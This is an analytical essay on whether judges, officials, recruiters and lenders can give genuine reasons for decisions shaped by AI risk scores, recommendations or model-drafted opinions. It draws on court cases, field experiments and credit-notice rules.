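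This is good evidence that judges don't let a score make their decisions, but much weaker evidence about how the score affects the reasons they give. A judge who would have jailed a defendant anyway might start citing the score instead of working through the facts, and a study that counts decisions would not detect that change.

### Wisconsin's demand for independent grounds

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court took a different approach, requiring any judge who considers a risk score to explain the other factors that independently support the sentence. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to two charges connected with a drive-by shooting, and the trial judge mentioned his high score on COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, when sending him to prison. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the score because the company kept its method secret. The court upheld his sentence but limited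 how judges may use such scores.

A Wisconsin judge who agrees with the score therefore has to write as much as one who disagrees, so disagreeing no longer takes extra work. The judge also has to find reasons in the case itself, which is fairly close to the test of giving a reason without the AI.

The rule can't ensure that those grounds influenced the judge's decision. Loomis's trial judge later said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score. He may have been right, but neither he nor anyone else could check. A file on a convicted person nearly always contains something that would support a longer sentence, such as an earlier offence. The people in the card-trick experiment had much less to draw on, and they still justified choices they had never made. A judge who was swayed by the score could meet the *Loomis* requirement by citing the person's criminal record, or by having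 a language model draft the passage.

The rule does guarantee that the defendant gets reasons he can dispute, and that a higher court can review whether those reasons are good enough.

### Clerks and doctors for whom agreement is safer

Clerks in Polish job centres had much less freedom than American judges, who are powerful and used to deciding for themselves. From 2014 a computer sorted unemployed people into three profiles based on an interview, and the profile determined what help they could get. A clerk could change the profile, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, reported that clerks did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. They had little time for each case and worried about how their supervisors would react. Poland abolished the system in 2019.

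Such a low figure suggests rubber-stamping but doesn't prove it. Clerks may have agreed with most of the profiles. Those who wanted a different result may also have found it easier to record the interview answers differently, which the statistics would count as agreement. Either way, almost every unemployed person received a profile for which no one had stated a reason.

Doctors may face a similar pressure from the courts. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports on simulated malpractice cases in which a radiologist had missed a brain bleed or lung cancer on a scan. When the radiologist had dismissed a warning from AI, 72.9% of mock jurors sided with the patient in the brain bleed case and 78.7% in the lung cancer case. Both figures were higher than when the AI had agreed with the radiologist.

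The jurors' view was understandable, because a radiologist who dismisses a warning had a chance to look again, which a colleague without the software did not. But the software also flags many harmless spots, and juries see only the cases in which the flag was correct. Jurors who were told how often the AI made mistakes were less likely to rule against the doctor.

This pressure pushes radiologists toward ordering more scans. A radiologist who overrides an "all clear" and orders another scan runs little risk of a lawsuit, while one who dismisses a flag may have to defend that choice years later. Michael Bernstein, who led the research, worries that doctors will respond by ordering scans patients don't need. The reason in the notes would then be something like "AI flagged a possible nodule, follow-up advised". That reason is true and specific to the case, but the radiologist could write it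 while believing the spot was harmless.

The threat of a lawsuit could also improve some of the reasons doctors give. A radiologist who expects to defend an override has a strong motive to record what she saw and why it didn't worry her. Bernstein and his colleagues have found that double-checking the AI's results could reduce doctors' malpractice risk, so jurors seem to give some credit for care. A useful experiment would show some mock juries a radiologist's specific written reason for dismissing the AI's flag and others only the words "no abnormality", to test whether the specific reason makes jurors less likely to find her liable.

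## Judges and officials whose reasons are drafted by a language model

A rule like Wisconsin's, which requires judges to write out independent grounds, works best if writing them takes some thought. It usually did when a person had to find the words. A language model can now produce pages of legal grounds for a result almost instantly, so a judge can still decide the case herself, as the law expects, but have the model write the reasons.

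### Deciding first and finding the grounds afterwards

*How do judges use large language models?* (Liu and Li, 2025) describes a court in the Chinese city of Shenzhen that systematically used a language model to generate judicial opinions, arguably before any other court in the world. The judge made an initial decision, the model generated reasoning to support it, and the judge then revised the reasoning and issued the final judgment. Liu and Li expect this order to last however good the models become, because the judge, not the machine, is accountable for the judgment.

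Suppose a tenant sues her former landlord for a deposit of 20,000 yuan, and the landlord says she ruined the floor. The judge finds the tenant evasive at the hearing, decides against her and asks a language model to draft the reasons. The draft cites the landlord's photographs and the damage clause in the lease, but omits the move-in inventory, which already lists a stained floor. The judge corrects a date and signs the draft.

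If the judge had written the opinion himself, he would have had to explain when the damage happened, and that might have led him to check the inventory. American judges sometimes say that an opinion "won't write", meaning that they can't find respectable grounds for the result they had in mind. That difficulty is a sign that the result may be wrong, and a judge who only edits a finished draft may never encounter it.

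Liu and Li similarly argue, drawing on behavioural research, that the sequence may amplify errors and biases by reinforcing what the judge already believed. In HKU Bulletin's *Technology in the Courtroom* (2025), Liu says that such a convenient tool may make judges less likely to write and think thoroughly, and that it is easy to direct a model to write anything. A judge might then feel surer of his first impression after reading a fluent argument for it, even though he had told the model to produce that argument.

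Liu and Li tested this in an experiment with real judges and found mixed evidence, so the worry is plausible but unproven. One reason to expect a small effect is that judges who write their own opinions also look for grounds to support a first impression. Even without software, people in the card-trick experiment defended choices they had never made. Letting a model write the opinion loses little if writing rarely changes a judge's mind. But if writing changes the result in one case out of 20, and those changes are improvements, a court with 100,000 cases a year could be getting 5,000 of them wrong without anyone noticing.

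The order of work also matters for the matching test. Reasons generated after a decision can't have caused it, so they match the judge's operative reason only if he told the model what it was or the model happened to produce it. If the judge only tells the model to "dismiss the claim", the model has to supply the grounds. If he adds that he disbelieved the tenant's account of the repairs, the model is mostly writing up his reason. An auditor could tell which happened by comparing the instruction with the judgment. Newsgd, a Guangdong news site, reports that the Shenzhen system makes the whole process traceable, so the court may already have the records.

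### Three cases a day

The court built its current system in 2024, and the system now covers 85 procedures, from filing a case to preparing documents. Zheng (2026) reports in *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster* that the city's judges handled an average of 744 cases each in 2025, 249 more than in 2024 and 261 more than the provincial average. Assuming 250 working days a year, each judge went from about two cases a day to about three.

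These are the court's own figures, and they don't separate the effect of the AI from other changes, such as a rise in the number of lawsuits. At three cases a day, a judge has less than three hours for each one, including any hearing and the time spent revising the draft. Dozens more Chinese cities are due to get the system.

*AI for China's Courts* (Sprick, 2026) quotes 2022 guidance from the Supreme People's Court that AI should never replace a judge in making a decision. *China's Top Court Draws Red Line on AI in Courtrooms* (Caixin Global, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the court's president, Zhang Jun, told the national legislature that AI must remain assistive and that only judges can bear judicial responsibility. The judge in the deposit case followed both rules. He made the decision, edited the draft and is responsible for the judgment, but he might struggle to explain it if the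 tenant's lawyer asked him about the inventory.

Sprick warns of a different danger, that judges may find it comforting to let AI "share responsibility" for a difficult decision, especially a politically sensitive one. Albright explained Kentucky's bail decisions in much the same way. But a model that only writes up a result the judge has already chosen protects the judge less from blame than one that recommends the result, so this danger is greater where judges ask the AI what to decide.

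There is also a good argument for machine drafting. Ferrari, Narang and Chien (2025), in *JudgeGPT*, point out that judges spend much of their time writing almost identical judgments. Ferrari is a federal judge in Brazil, which has one of the world's highest litigation rates and whose courts are building their own generative AI systems. A judge with 200 nearly identical claims works out the reason once and reuses it, with or without AI. She does almost as much reasoning if software drafts the next judgment, unless that case only looks like the others.

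### The Pakistani field experiment

Pakistan's courts have 2.26 million pending cases and fewer than two judges per 100,000 people. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) ran the first large field experiment of its kind to test whether AI could help. They built a chatbot with the Pakistani judiciary, also called JudgeGPT but unrelated to Ferrari's article. It uses OpenAI's GPT-4 models, searches about 129,000 Pakistani judgments and statutes, and uses footnotes to cite the passages it finds.

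About half of the country's trial judges took part, 1,559 in all. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups:

- 1,197 judges got JudgeGPT and six 90-minute online classes on using it in their work, including how to check its answers.
- 180 judges got JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law.
- 182 judges got only the general course.

The specific classes greatly increased judges' use of JudgeGPT. Judges who took them logged in about 56 times and sent about 212 prompts, compared with 10 logins and 25 prompts for those who had the tool with the general course.

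Court records were available only for whole districts, so Mehmood and colleagues compared districts by the share of their judges who had received the tool and the specific classes in spring 2024. The median district, where this share was about 20%, resolved an estimated 1,848 more cases in the year than a district with no such judges, an increase of 6.3% over the average. The rate of appeals fell by less than 1%, and the fall was not statistically significant after the strictest corrections.

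A rough calculation gives some reason for caution about the 6.3% increase in resolved cases. If a fifth of the judges produced the whole increase, each resolved nearly a third more cases. Judges in the study had been deciding an average of 115 cases a month, so that would be about 36 extra cases a month, or eight a week. These judges sent JudgeGPT about five prompts a week, and it is hard to see how one prompt could lead to more than one extra case. The districts were similar beforehand, but judges had volunteered for the study, and the records cover only one year after the training began. Still, in an IEEE Spectrum article reposted by Telkom University, the economist David Autor calls the gain credible and thinks it will probably grow.

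### What the judges wrote and what they asked for

Mehmood and colleagues also collected about 4,000 opinions that judges wrote before and after the courses. A detection program classed more of the later text by judges with JudgeGPT as AI-generated, although the difference could be due to chance for those who took the specific classes (p = 0.194). The opinions' length, readability and number of legal arguments hardly changed.

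To measure quality, Mehmood and colleagues had a GPT model compare earlier and later opinions by the same judge on clarity, presentation of the facts and legal reasoning. It rated the later opinion better in 59% of comparisons for judges with the tool and the specific classes, and in 42% for judges without the tool. Because a GPT model might rate text higher when another GPT model had polished it, the researchers also asked two experienced Pakistani lawyers to judge a sample without knowing which opinions were which. The lawyers' combined verdict matched the model's 70.6% of the time, and the lawyers agreed with each other 73.0% of the time. The scores therefore probably reflect something that lawyers value, though they may also reflect style.

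The chat logs give a rare view of what judges hand over to AI. Mehmood and colleagues sorted the prompts into three main kinds, shown here with invented examples:

| What the judge wanted | Share of prompts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| An explanation of law or procedure | Nearly 60% | "What must a buyer prove to enforce an oral agreement to sell land?" |
| Text for a conclusion the judge had already reached | About 20% | "I am refusing bail because he threatened a witness. Put this in a formal order." |
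| The decision, its reasoning, or an opinion written with little input from the judge | About 20% | "Here are the pleadings. Who should win, and why?" |

Judges may be asking a chatbot to do the core of their job in only a small share of their cases, even though a fifth is a large share of their prompts. A fifth of 212 prompts is about 42, and an average judge decides roughly 1,000 cases in the nine or so months those prompts cover. Even if every prompt concerned a different case, judges would have delegated the decision or its reasoning in about 4% of cases. That is an average, and some judges must have done it much more often.

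The specific classes moved judges towards editing and summarising, and away from open-ended legal questions, where the model is more likely to invent an answer. They also seem to have encouraged judges to decide first and then have the AI carry out the decision. Mehmood and colleagues regard this sequence as good practice because the judge stays in charge, but it worries Liu and Li. A judge who asks for a draft after deciding keeps control of the result but gives up a chance to discover that it is hard to justify.

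### Why better opinions don't show that judges can defend them

The quality scores apply to finished opinions, which the judge and JudgeGPT may have written together. They give some evidence of whether the reasons are specific to the case, because a good opinion has to deal with the facts, but no evidence on the other three tests.

Two Pakistani judges could get the same improved score after a year with the tool, even if only one of them had become better at writing opinions without it. She might have read hundreds of clear drafts and learned to set out the evidence for both sides before choosing between them. The other judge might have pasted in his notes and tidied the result, and he would now write a worse opinion by himself than he did a year ago because he is out of practice.

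The appeals figures don't distinguish them either. An appeal challenges the judgment, and other judges hear it without calling the original judge to explain what he meant. A well-written opinion might also persuade a losing party not to appeal, whether or not the decision was right. Reversals would be more informative, but they take years.

An unaided test like the one proposed for doctors would be fairly easy to add, because the researchers have already assigned the judges to groups at random. The Federal Judicial Academy, which trains these judges, could have some from each group decide a short case without AI and then answer a senior judge's questions about the losing side's best argument. The first judge should do well on this test and the second badly.

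The judges' use of other AI tools would complicate this test. In the follow-up survey, about 55% of the judges without JudgeGPT described themselves as frequent users of generative AI, presumably ordinary chatbots. The experiment therefore compared judges who had a special tool with judges who often used another one, and it doesn't show how judges write after a year without any AI.

### What American judges report

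For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026), Jaitley, Linna and colleagues surveyed a random sample of 502 US federal judges in December 2025 and received 112 replies. More than 60% of those who replied had used an AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily. Legal research was by far the most common use, at 30%.

Very few judges reported using AI to write reasons. Of the 110 who answered this question, two (1.8%) drafted orders, opinions or other filed documents with it, three (2.7%) edited such documents with it, and two (1.8%) used it to "make decisions". The true numbers could well be higher, because most of the sample did not reply and a judge may not like to admit, even in a confidential survey, that software drafts her opinions. Judges also reported more AI use by others in their chambers than by themselves, and some did not know what their staff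 did with it.

Xavier Rodriguez, a Texas federal judge who co-wrote the survey, told the Washington Post reporter Daniel Wu that he sometimes has AI draft a ruling after he has decided the case, in areas of law he knows particularly well. *Judges using AI to draft rulings, prepare for hearings* (Wu, 2026) also describes two state judges who use AI to help with drafts and say they don't let it decide. Rodriguez's restriction to areas he knows well is sensible, because a judge with two decades of experience can probably defend a ruling in his own specialty even if AI drafted it, and he is more likely to spot a bad argument there. The restriction protects a newly appointed judge much less, since she may not know any area that well.

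In 2025, two other federal judges, Henry Wingate in Mississippi and Julien Neals in New Jersey, issued orders that nobody had checked. The orders cited cases that don't exist and attributed invented quotations to the parties. After lawyers in the cases noticed the mistakes, the judges blamed a clerk and an intern who had used AI, and Neals banned generative AI from research and drafting in his chambers.

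These orders fail the test of questioning, because no judge can defend a made-up quotation. But invented cases are easy to catch, since anyone can look them up, and better tools should produce fewer of them. It is much harder to catch an order that cites real cases correctly and reaches a reasonable result on grounds the judge never thought about, because a lawyer reading it would find nothing to object to.

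### Nevada's five-minute rulings

In Shenzhen the judge chooses the result before the model writes, but Nevada's employment department planned to have a model write before an official decided appeals over unemployment benefits. Pasquale describes a Google AI system that would read the hearing transcript and the evidence, recommend whether to approve, deny or modify the claim, and supply its analysis. An official called a referee would review this document and sign it if she agreed. If she disagreed, she would revise it, and the department would investigate the discrepancy.

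The department hoped to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. A one-hour hearing produces a transcript of about 9,000 words, which takes a fast reader half an hour. A referee who had conducted the hearing might remember enough to check the analysis in five minutes, but anyone else would have to trust it. Like the bank's rule on overrides, the plan makes agreeing easier than disagreeing.

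The referee may be the last person able to correct factual errors in the draft because, as critics of the plan noted, a Nevada court can't substitute its own judgment for the referee's. Suppose the model writes that a warehouse worker quit, but the transcript shows that her manager told her not to come back. If the referee signs the draft without reading the transcript, a court might have to accept the model's finding.

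### Whether a person has to do the reasoning

Pasquale argues that in many cases the law should require a human to give the reasons for a decision, in response to the arguments people actually made. He thinks an opinion should reflect real intellectual and emotional engagement with a case, and that a chatbot only simulates this.

His main legal support is *Tickner v Chapman* (1995), an Australian case about a proposed bridge to Hindmarsh Island. First Nations women objected that the site was sacred, but they did not want to make their reasons public. A statute required the minister to consider the representations people had made about the site, but he relied on a summary of important ones. The Federal Court found this inadequate. Justice Burchett accepted that staff could help a minister find out what the documents contained, but the minister had to understand and evaluate the arguments himself.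 Justice Kiefel reasoned that a minister who reads only a summary considers "someone else's view" of the representations.

Pasquale accepts that making a minister read all the submissions in a later case, which ran to more than 700 pages, would be excessive. But he thinks the minister should still consider the core arguments, and that if there are too many cases for that, the government needs more ministers or Parliament should let other people decide.

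*Tickner* is a strong argument against a referee who signs an AI's analysis without knowing the evidence, but a weaker one against the judge in Shenzhen, who heard both sides in the deposit case before deciding. The duty to consider concerns what a person does before the decision, not who writes it up. A minister who read every representation and made up his mind before having an assistant write the statement of reasons would have satisfied Burchett. So the case supports a human duty to read and weigh the arguments, but Pasquale needs further support for a human duty to write the reasons.

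Liu and Li's argument could supply a reason for judges to write their own opinions. If writing reasons helps judges notice their mistakes, then a duty to decide carefully includes some duty to write. If it doesn't, the case for human authorship rests mostly on what the losing party is owed. A person who loses her benefits may reasonably feel that the official who took them away should at least have to write out why. This is a serious moral claim, but experiments on the quality of opinions could not confirm or refute it.

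Any such duty would be hard to enforce. Pasquale discusses a proposal by the law professor Adam Samaha for "thoughtfulness audits", which would check whether officials had really considered a case. Samaha has doubts about them because rubber-stamping is difficult to define, let alone prove, and even random audits cost money. He also thinks rubber-stamping is sometimes justified, for instance when it produces good enough decisions at a tolerable cost.

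### The comparison with law clerks

Judges have long had help with their opinions, and in many American courts a law clerk, usually a recent graduate, writes a first draft for the judge to edit. If that is acceptable, it isn't obvious why a language model's draft should be worse. *Can Doctrine Harness Silicon Law Clerks?* (Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kruse, 2026) makes the comparison in its title.

The first of Pasquale's two replies is that a clerk applies legal reasoning to a world she has experienced, while a model merely predicts the next word. This difference may matter to a litigant who wants some human understanding of her situation, but it has little effect on the judge's ability to give reasons, because a judge who signs a brilliant clerk's draft without thinking it through is no better prepared for questions than one who signs a chatbot's.

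His second reply is that the comparison is irrelevant wherever the law requires the decision-maker's own mind to engage with the arguments. That is more persuasive, but it applies equally to clerks. A judge who approves whatever her clerk writes has the same problem, which long predates language models. Engel and colleagues explain that many legal realists regard the written opinion as camouflage for the real reasons behind a decision. If the realists are right, opinions drafted entirely by people often fail the matching test too, and AI may not make such failures much more common.

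Clerks and models still differ in practice. A judge can ask a clerk why she relied on one precedent and not another, and the clerk can refer to what she actually read and thought. A chatbot will answer the same question, but its answer may not describe how it produced the draft. A good clerk may also tell the judge that she can't find sound reasons for the intended ruling. Liu's remark that it is easy to direct a model to write anything suggests that judges can't rely on software to flag this problem, though they could ask it to. Rodriguez already uses AI to look for weaknesses in a plaintiff's argument, and a judge could use it the same way on her own draft.

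Clerks are also slow, which limits how many opinions a judge can sign without thinking about them. And they differ from one another, whereas one model might draft for thousands of judges. Engel and colleagues expect lawyers to learn how to write submissions that win a favourable assessment from the AI. They tested seven language models on human rights cases and found that giving the models organised access to legal doctrine brought both their results and their reasons closer to the court's. That should make drafts better and perhaps harder to manipulate, but it would not affect whether the judge who signs a draft could have written it.

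Drafting opinions also trains clerks, some of whom later become judges. A federal judge quoted in LawNext's *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work* (2026) worries about students who let AI think and write for them, because "the undergraduate students of 2025 are the law clerks of 2030". A judge who learned to write opinions before 2020 can compare a model's draft with what she would have written, but a clerk who has only edited such drafts will be less able to do this if she becomes a judge.

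## Recruiters who screen applicants with AI recommendations

The judge in Shenzhen who signed a machine-drafted opinion had at least heard both sides. A recruiter can follow an AI recommendation to reject an applicant without opening the application, in which case there is no human reason for the rejection.

### Applicants below the cut-off

A company that advertises for a warehouse supervisor might get 400 applications and use software to rank them by how well they match the advertisement. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) simulated one way of doing this in *No Thoughts Just AI*. They used a language model to turn the job description and each résumé into lists of numbers representing their content. They then ranked the résumés by how similar their numbers were to the job description's and kept the top 10%.

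In the warehouse example, the top 10% is 40 people. The recruiter reads their résumés and invites eight to interviews. She can probably say why she turned down the other 32, but she has no opinion about the remaining 360. If Daniel, who came 212th, asks why he didn't get an interview, she can honestly tell him his rank, but he would learn nothing about his case from it. Or she can open his résumé for the first time, notice that he has never run a night shift, and tell him that. It might be a good reason to reject him, but it can't be why the company rejected him last week.

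She could also defend the rule by saying that the company reads only the 40 closest matches. Daniel could argue with that reason only if he could find out what lowered his score.

Recruiters left applications unread before they had ranking software. A recruiter with 400 paper applications and one free afternoon might read only the first 40 to arrive, and nobody would have a reason for rejecting the rest. Ranking is probably fairer to good applicants than reading in order of arrival, but a score next to every name makes the unread applications look as if someone has assessed them.

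It is unclear how many applicants end up in Daniel's position. Wilson and colleagues cite a 2024 survey in which only 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review, and they infer that people usually take part in the decision. But the survey counted companies, not applicants, and a company could truthfully report human review if a recruiter scrolled down the list and rejected the bottom 360 with one click.

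### The lawsuits against Workday and Eightfold

US law doesn't generally require private employers to tell applicants why they were rejected, so applicants who suspect that software rejected them have had to sue. Workday sells hiring software to thousands of employers. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case from 2023, a job applicant alleges that this software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers had considered him (Hale 2026, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*). In June 2026 the judge allowed claims under California law to proceed because Workday has its headquarters in the state (Law360, *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*).

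Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises Workday's latest filings, from 10 November 2026. The dispute concerns three features, which compare résumés with job postings, measure how well an application matches a vacancy, and find past applicants for recruiters to consider. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It argues that recruiters and managers at each employer decide whom to reject, so a court could only examine the matter job by job. It also wants to break up a group of more than 15,000 people who have joined the age discrimination claim, because it sees no evidence that its AI scored most of them. The judge will hear both requests on 9 March 2027 and has not yet ruled on these arguments.

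If Workday is right, every rejected applicant was turned down by a recruiter or manager who could in principle explain why. That fits the 32 people whose résumés the warehouse recruiter read, but it fits Daniel badly. Asked why he was rejected, the recruiter would have to say that the software ranked him 212th, while the software company would say that the recruiter made the decision.

Workday points out that the plaintiffs reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that hadn't. This helps Workday, but it also shows how little an applicant like Daniel can learn from a rejection. And it suggests that AI isn't to blame for the silence, since employers without the disputed features didn't explain their decisions either.

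The plaintiffs could win without anyone explaining any individual rejection, because statistics about groups can be evidence of discrimination. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age, because the data contained no ages, and declined to give an opinion on causation.

The other case, *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, is more about what an applicant gets to see. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) describes it as a test of whether AI hiring scores fall under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which regulates reports that companies compile about people. The act requires employers to give a person a copy of such a report before rejecting them because of it, and the person can dispute mistakes. The question was still open in October 2026. If the plaintiffs win, someone like Daniel might discover that the software had missed one of his jobs. He could then dispute the error,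 but the recruiter still wouldn't have to give him a reason for the rejection, whereas people in the US who are refused a loan already have a right to reasons.

### Grounds that fit either candidate

The recruiter does read the 40 applications at the top, but a recommendation can affect how she judges them. Wilson and colleagues tested this with 528 Americans, most of whom had little or no hiring experience. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Four of the candidates had similar qualifications, and of these, two were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was plainly unsuitable. The researchers simulated the AI's recommendations so that they could control how biased the advice was.

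For high-status jobs such as construction manager, the results were as follows:

| AI recommendations | Chance that a participant chose mostly white candidates |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| One white and one non-white candidate | 49% |
| Moderate preference for white candidates | 75% |
| Moderate preference for non-white candidates | 25% |
| White candidates only | 90% |
| Non-white candidates only | 9% |

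These effects are large, but the participants gave up very little by following the AI. They had to choose three of four equally good candidates, so they were bound to favour one group, and the recommendation was a convenient way to break the tie. The experiment doesn't show that they would have passed over a clearly better candidate.

When two applicants are equally qualified, it is hard to check the reasons given for choosing one of them. A participant who picks Todd over Jamal could write that Todd has years of experience on building sites. That reason would be specific and true, and the participant could defend it if asked about Todd. But because Jamal's résumé is just as good, no single note would reveal the AI's influence.

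Wilson and colleagues didn't collect notes, but they asked participants how important the recommendations had been, which allows a rough version of the matching test. Some answered "not important". Of these participants, those whose AI had strongly favoured the groups that stereotypes associate with each job made choices that differed by only about 4 percentage points from choices made without AI, so their answer was nearly right. For those whose AI had gone strongly against the stereotypes, the difference was 49 points. This was an exploratory analysis of one question with three possible answers, and the first group may have had preferences that matched the AI's recommendations.

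Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* describes a large résumé experiment with racially biased AI and concludes that people can't adequately identify such bias in their own decisions. The 49-point shift supports that conclusion, but the 4-point one doesn't. Even participants who rated the AI's recommendations as poor quality became about 45 points less likely to favour white candidates for high-status jobs when it recommended only non-white ones.

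### A fact that only the recruiter has

A recruiter sometimes knows something important about an applicant that the software doesn't, perhaps because she has met the applicant. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) studied how seeing the AI's reasoning affects people's use of such knowledge in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*.

In their experiment, 752 people acted as hiring managers, and about 60% had some hiring experience. Each judged 40 fictional candidates, using ten past hiring decisions as a guide. For the first 20 candidates, participants saw ratings from 1 to 5 for education and experience. For the other 20, they also saw a rating for personality fit, which represented an impression formed in person. The AI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, never had the fit rating, and the researchers told participants this.

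Participants decided on each candidate by themselves, then saw the AI's recommendation and decided again, earning 7.5 cents for every correct decision. A third saw no reasoning with the recommendation, a third saw one paragraph of reasoning, and a third saw a longer text with three arguments.

| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI, without the fit rating | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
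| Agreed with the AI, with the fit rating | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy from the first 20 candidates to the second 20 (percentage points) | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

Everyone used the fit rating well. But people who saw the AI's reasoning stayed closer to its recommendations, even though they knew the AI lacked an important rating. Seeing three arguments had about the same effect as seeing one.

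"Crowds out" is a strong term for a difference of four percentage points, which is less than one extra agreement in 20 candidates. The gains in accuracy are also hard to compare, because people who saw reasoning did slightly better on the first 20 candidates, where following the AI was sensible, and so had less room to improve. Still, participants had committed to a decision before they saw the AI's, which should have made them harder to sway than a recruiter who sees the recommendation first.

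One candidate in the experiment was rated 1 for education and 3 for experience. The AI argued against hiring her because the company had turned down someone with the same experience and a much better education, rated 4. It added that the company had hired people rated 1 for education only when their experience was exceptional.

Now suppose that Leila's fit rating was 5, and that the earlier candidate's was 2. In the formula that determined who was a good hire, each point of education counted for 1, each point of experience for 1.2 and each point of fit for 1.5:

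- Leila: 1 + 3.6 + 7.5 = 12.1
- The earlier candidate: 4 + 3.6 + 3 = 10.6

Grace, the hiring manager, first decides to hire Leila because she interviewed so well. Then Grace reads the AI's argument against hiring her, finds it sensible and changes her mind. Grace writes, "We turned down someone with the same experience and a much stronger degree." That comparison is misleading, and Leila is the better prospect.

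Grace's note is specific and accurate. It may even give her real reason, since the comparison changed her mind. But it leaves out Leila's interview, because Grace took her argument from software that had no data on it. Anyone reading the file later would think nothing had counted in Leila's favour. If a colleague asks why the best interview of the week made no difference, Grace may not have an answer, because she never weighed it against the degree.

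Chen and colleagues recorded decisions but not notes, so nobody knows how often people would write what Grace wrote. She could instead have written "Excellent interview, but too little education", which would have kept the interview on record. Researchers could measure how often each happens by adding a text box for notes to the same experiment. They could then count how many people who switched from hiring to rejecting a candidate with a high fit rating still mentioned fit.

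### When recruiters overrule better software

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua argues that people stop making an effort when AI is very good, so a worse tool can lead to better decisions. He hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 applications each for a software engineering job. They judged only the applicants' mathematical ability, which he could check against their scores on an international test of adult skills. Some recruiters worked alone. Others had software that was right in about 75%, 85% or nearly all cases, and he told them how accurate it was.

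Recruiters working without AI spent about 20 seconds on each application. Those with the 75% tool spent about ten seconds longer, and those with the 85% tool took about as long as those without AI. The paper's title is a little misleading, because the better tool didn't make recruiters any quicker than they would have been without it.

The evidence on accuracy is weaker. Recruiters made the right decision 72.3% of the time alone, about 75.4% with the weaker tool and about 74.4% with the better one. The gap between the two tools could easily be due to chance. Users of the weaker tool did better on a ten-point score that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it, but the difference was only borderline statistically significant. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that this result would replicate. He also points out that the instructions described the two tools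 with different words as well as different numbers, so the wording might have caused any difference.

Collins makes a more damaging point, which is that the better tool would have been right 85% of the time if the recruiters had left it alone. They followed it in about 74% of cases and overruled it in the other 26%. For their accuracy to end up near 74%, roughly 18 of every 26 overrides must have been mistakes. (The equivalent figures for the weaker tool are hard to believe. Recruiters apparently followed it only 53% of the time, which would mean that they caught nearly all its errors while overruling almost a third of its correct recommendations.)

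Dell'Acqua didn't ask recruiters for reasons, but those who overruled the better tool presumably had their own. These usually led to the wrong answer. A company that only wants applicants who are good at mathematics would do better with recruiters who accept the software's recommendation and can't explain it. Most jobs require more than mathematical ability, and a recruiter who has spoken to an applicant has information that the recruiters in this experiment lacked. But recruiters can't form much of a reason about anyone in 20 seconds, with or without AI.

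### Overriding because the software looks biased

Explanations might help recruiters decide which recommendations to override. Jakob Schoeffer, Maria De-Arteaga and Niklas Kühl tested this on a related task, which Gallaga describes in *When Should Humans Override AI?*. An AI system used short biographies to predict whether each person was a teacher or a professor. Participants read the biographies, with the words behind the system's predictions highlighted, and decided whether to overrule it. Some explanations highlighted relevant words, such as "research" or "schools", and others highlighted words like "he" and "she".

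People were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the AI when the explanation highlighted gender, because they suspected bias. But those overrides were no more accurate than the ones people made when the explanation highlighted relevant words.

Their suspicion was reasonable, since "she" is a bad reason to conclude that someone teaches in a school. But that only justifies distrusting the prediction. The woman may still be a schoolteacher, and the participant has to check the biography for evidence about her work to find out. Similarly, a recruiter who moves an applicant up from the bottom of the list with the note "software appears to penalise women" has given a specific and possibly true reason for ignoring the score, but the recruiter still needs a separate reason to interview the applicant.

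## Lenders whose reasons are computed from a credit model

Unlike Daniel, who came 212th for the warehouse job, the decorator who asked his bank for $20,000 has a legal right to a reason. Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, the rule that implements it, a lender that refuses an application must give its specific reasons or tell the applicant that he can ask for them. Lenders have had this duty since the 1970s, and for much of that time a formula has chosen the reasons, so a lender can give them without any employee having to think of them.

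### What a refusal notice has to contain

The rule, reproduced in BankersOnline's *Reg B adverse action*, requires lenders to give specific reasons, including the principal ones. A lender can't just tell an applicant that he fell short of its internal standards or missed its qualifying score. The loan officer therefore can't write "scored 540" as the only reason, even if she based her decision on that score.

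The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the agency responsible for the rule, says in its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, that the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". So the law applies two of the four tests, because a stated reason must be specific and must match the operative reason.

Regulation B, the US rule on credit notices, doesn't test whether lenders can answer questions about their reasons. Its official commentary says a lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against an applicant, so a notice can say "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. If the age of an applicant's car lowered his score, the notice must say so, even if he can't see how that relates to repaying a loan. The commentary adds that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

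The source of the reasons depends on how the lender decided. If the lender refused the loan on the score alone, the reasons must come from the factors in the score. If a person decided, the reasons must come from the parts of the file that she reviewed. If the score fell into a gray band and an officer then refused the loan, the reasons must come from both.

Suppose a score of 540 was an outright fail, and the officer gave irregular income as the reason. If the software doesn't score irregular income, her reason breaks the rule, even if it is true and sensible.

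### One score and two main reasons

A simpler lender might score people on four factors and approve anyone with at least 200 points. An applicant with 175 would be denied. The commentary describes two acceptable ways to find the main reasons. The lender can compare his points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. Either way, the main reasons are the factors on which he falls furthest below the average.

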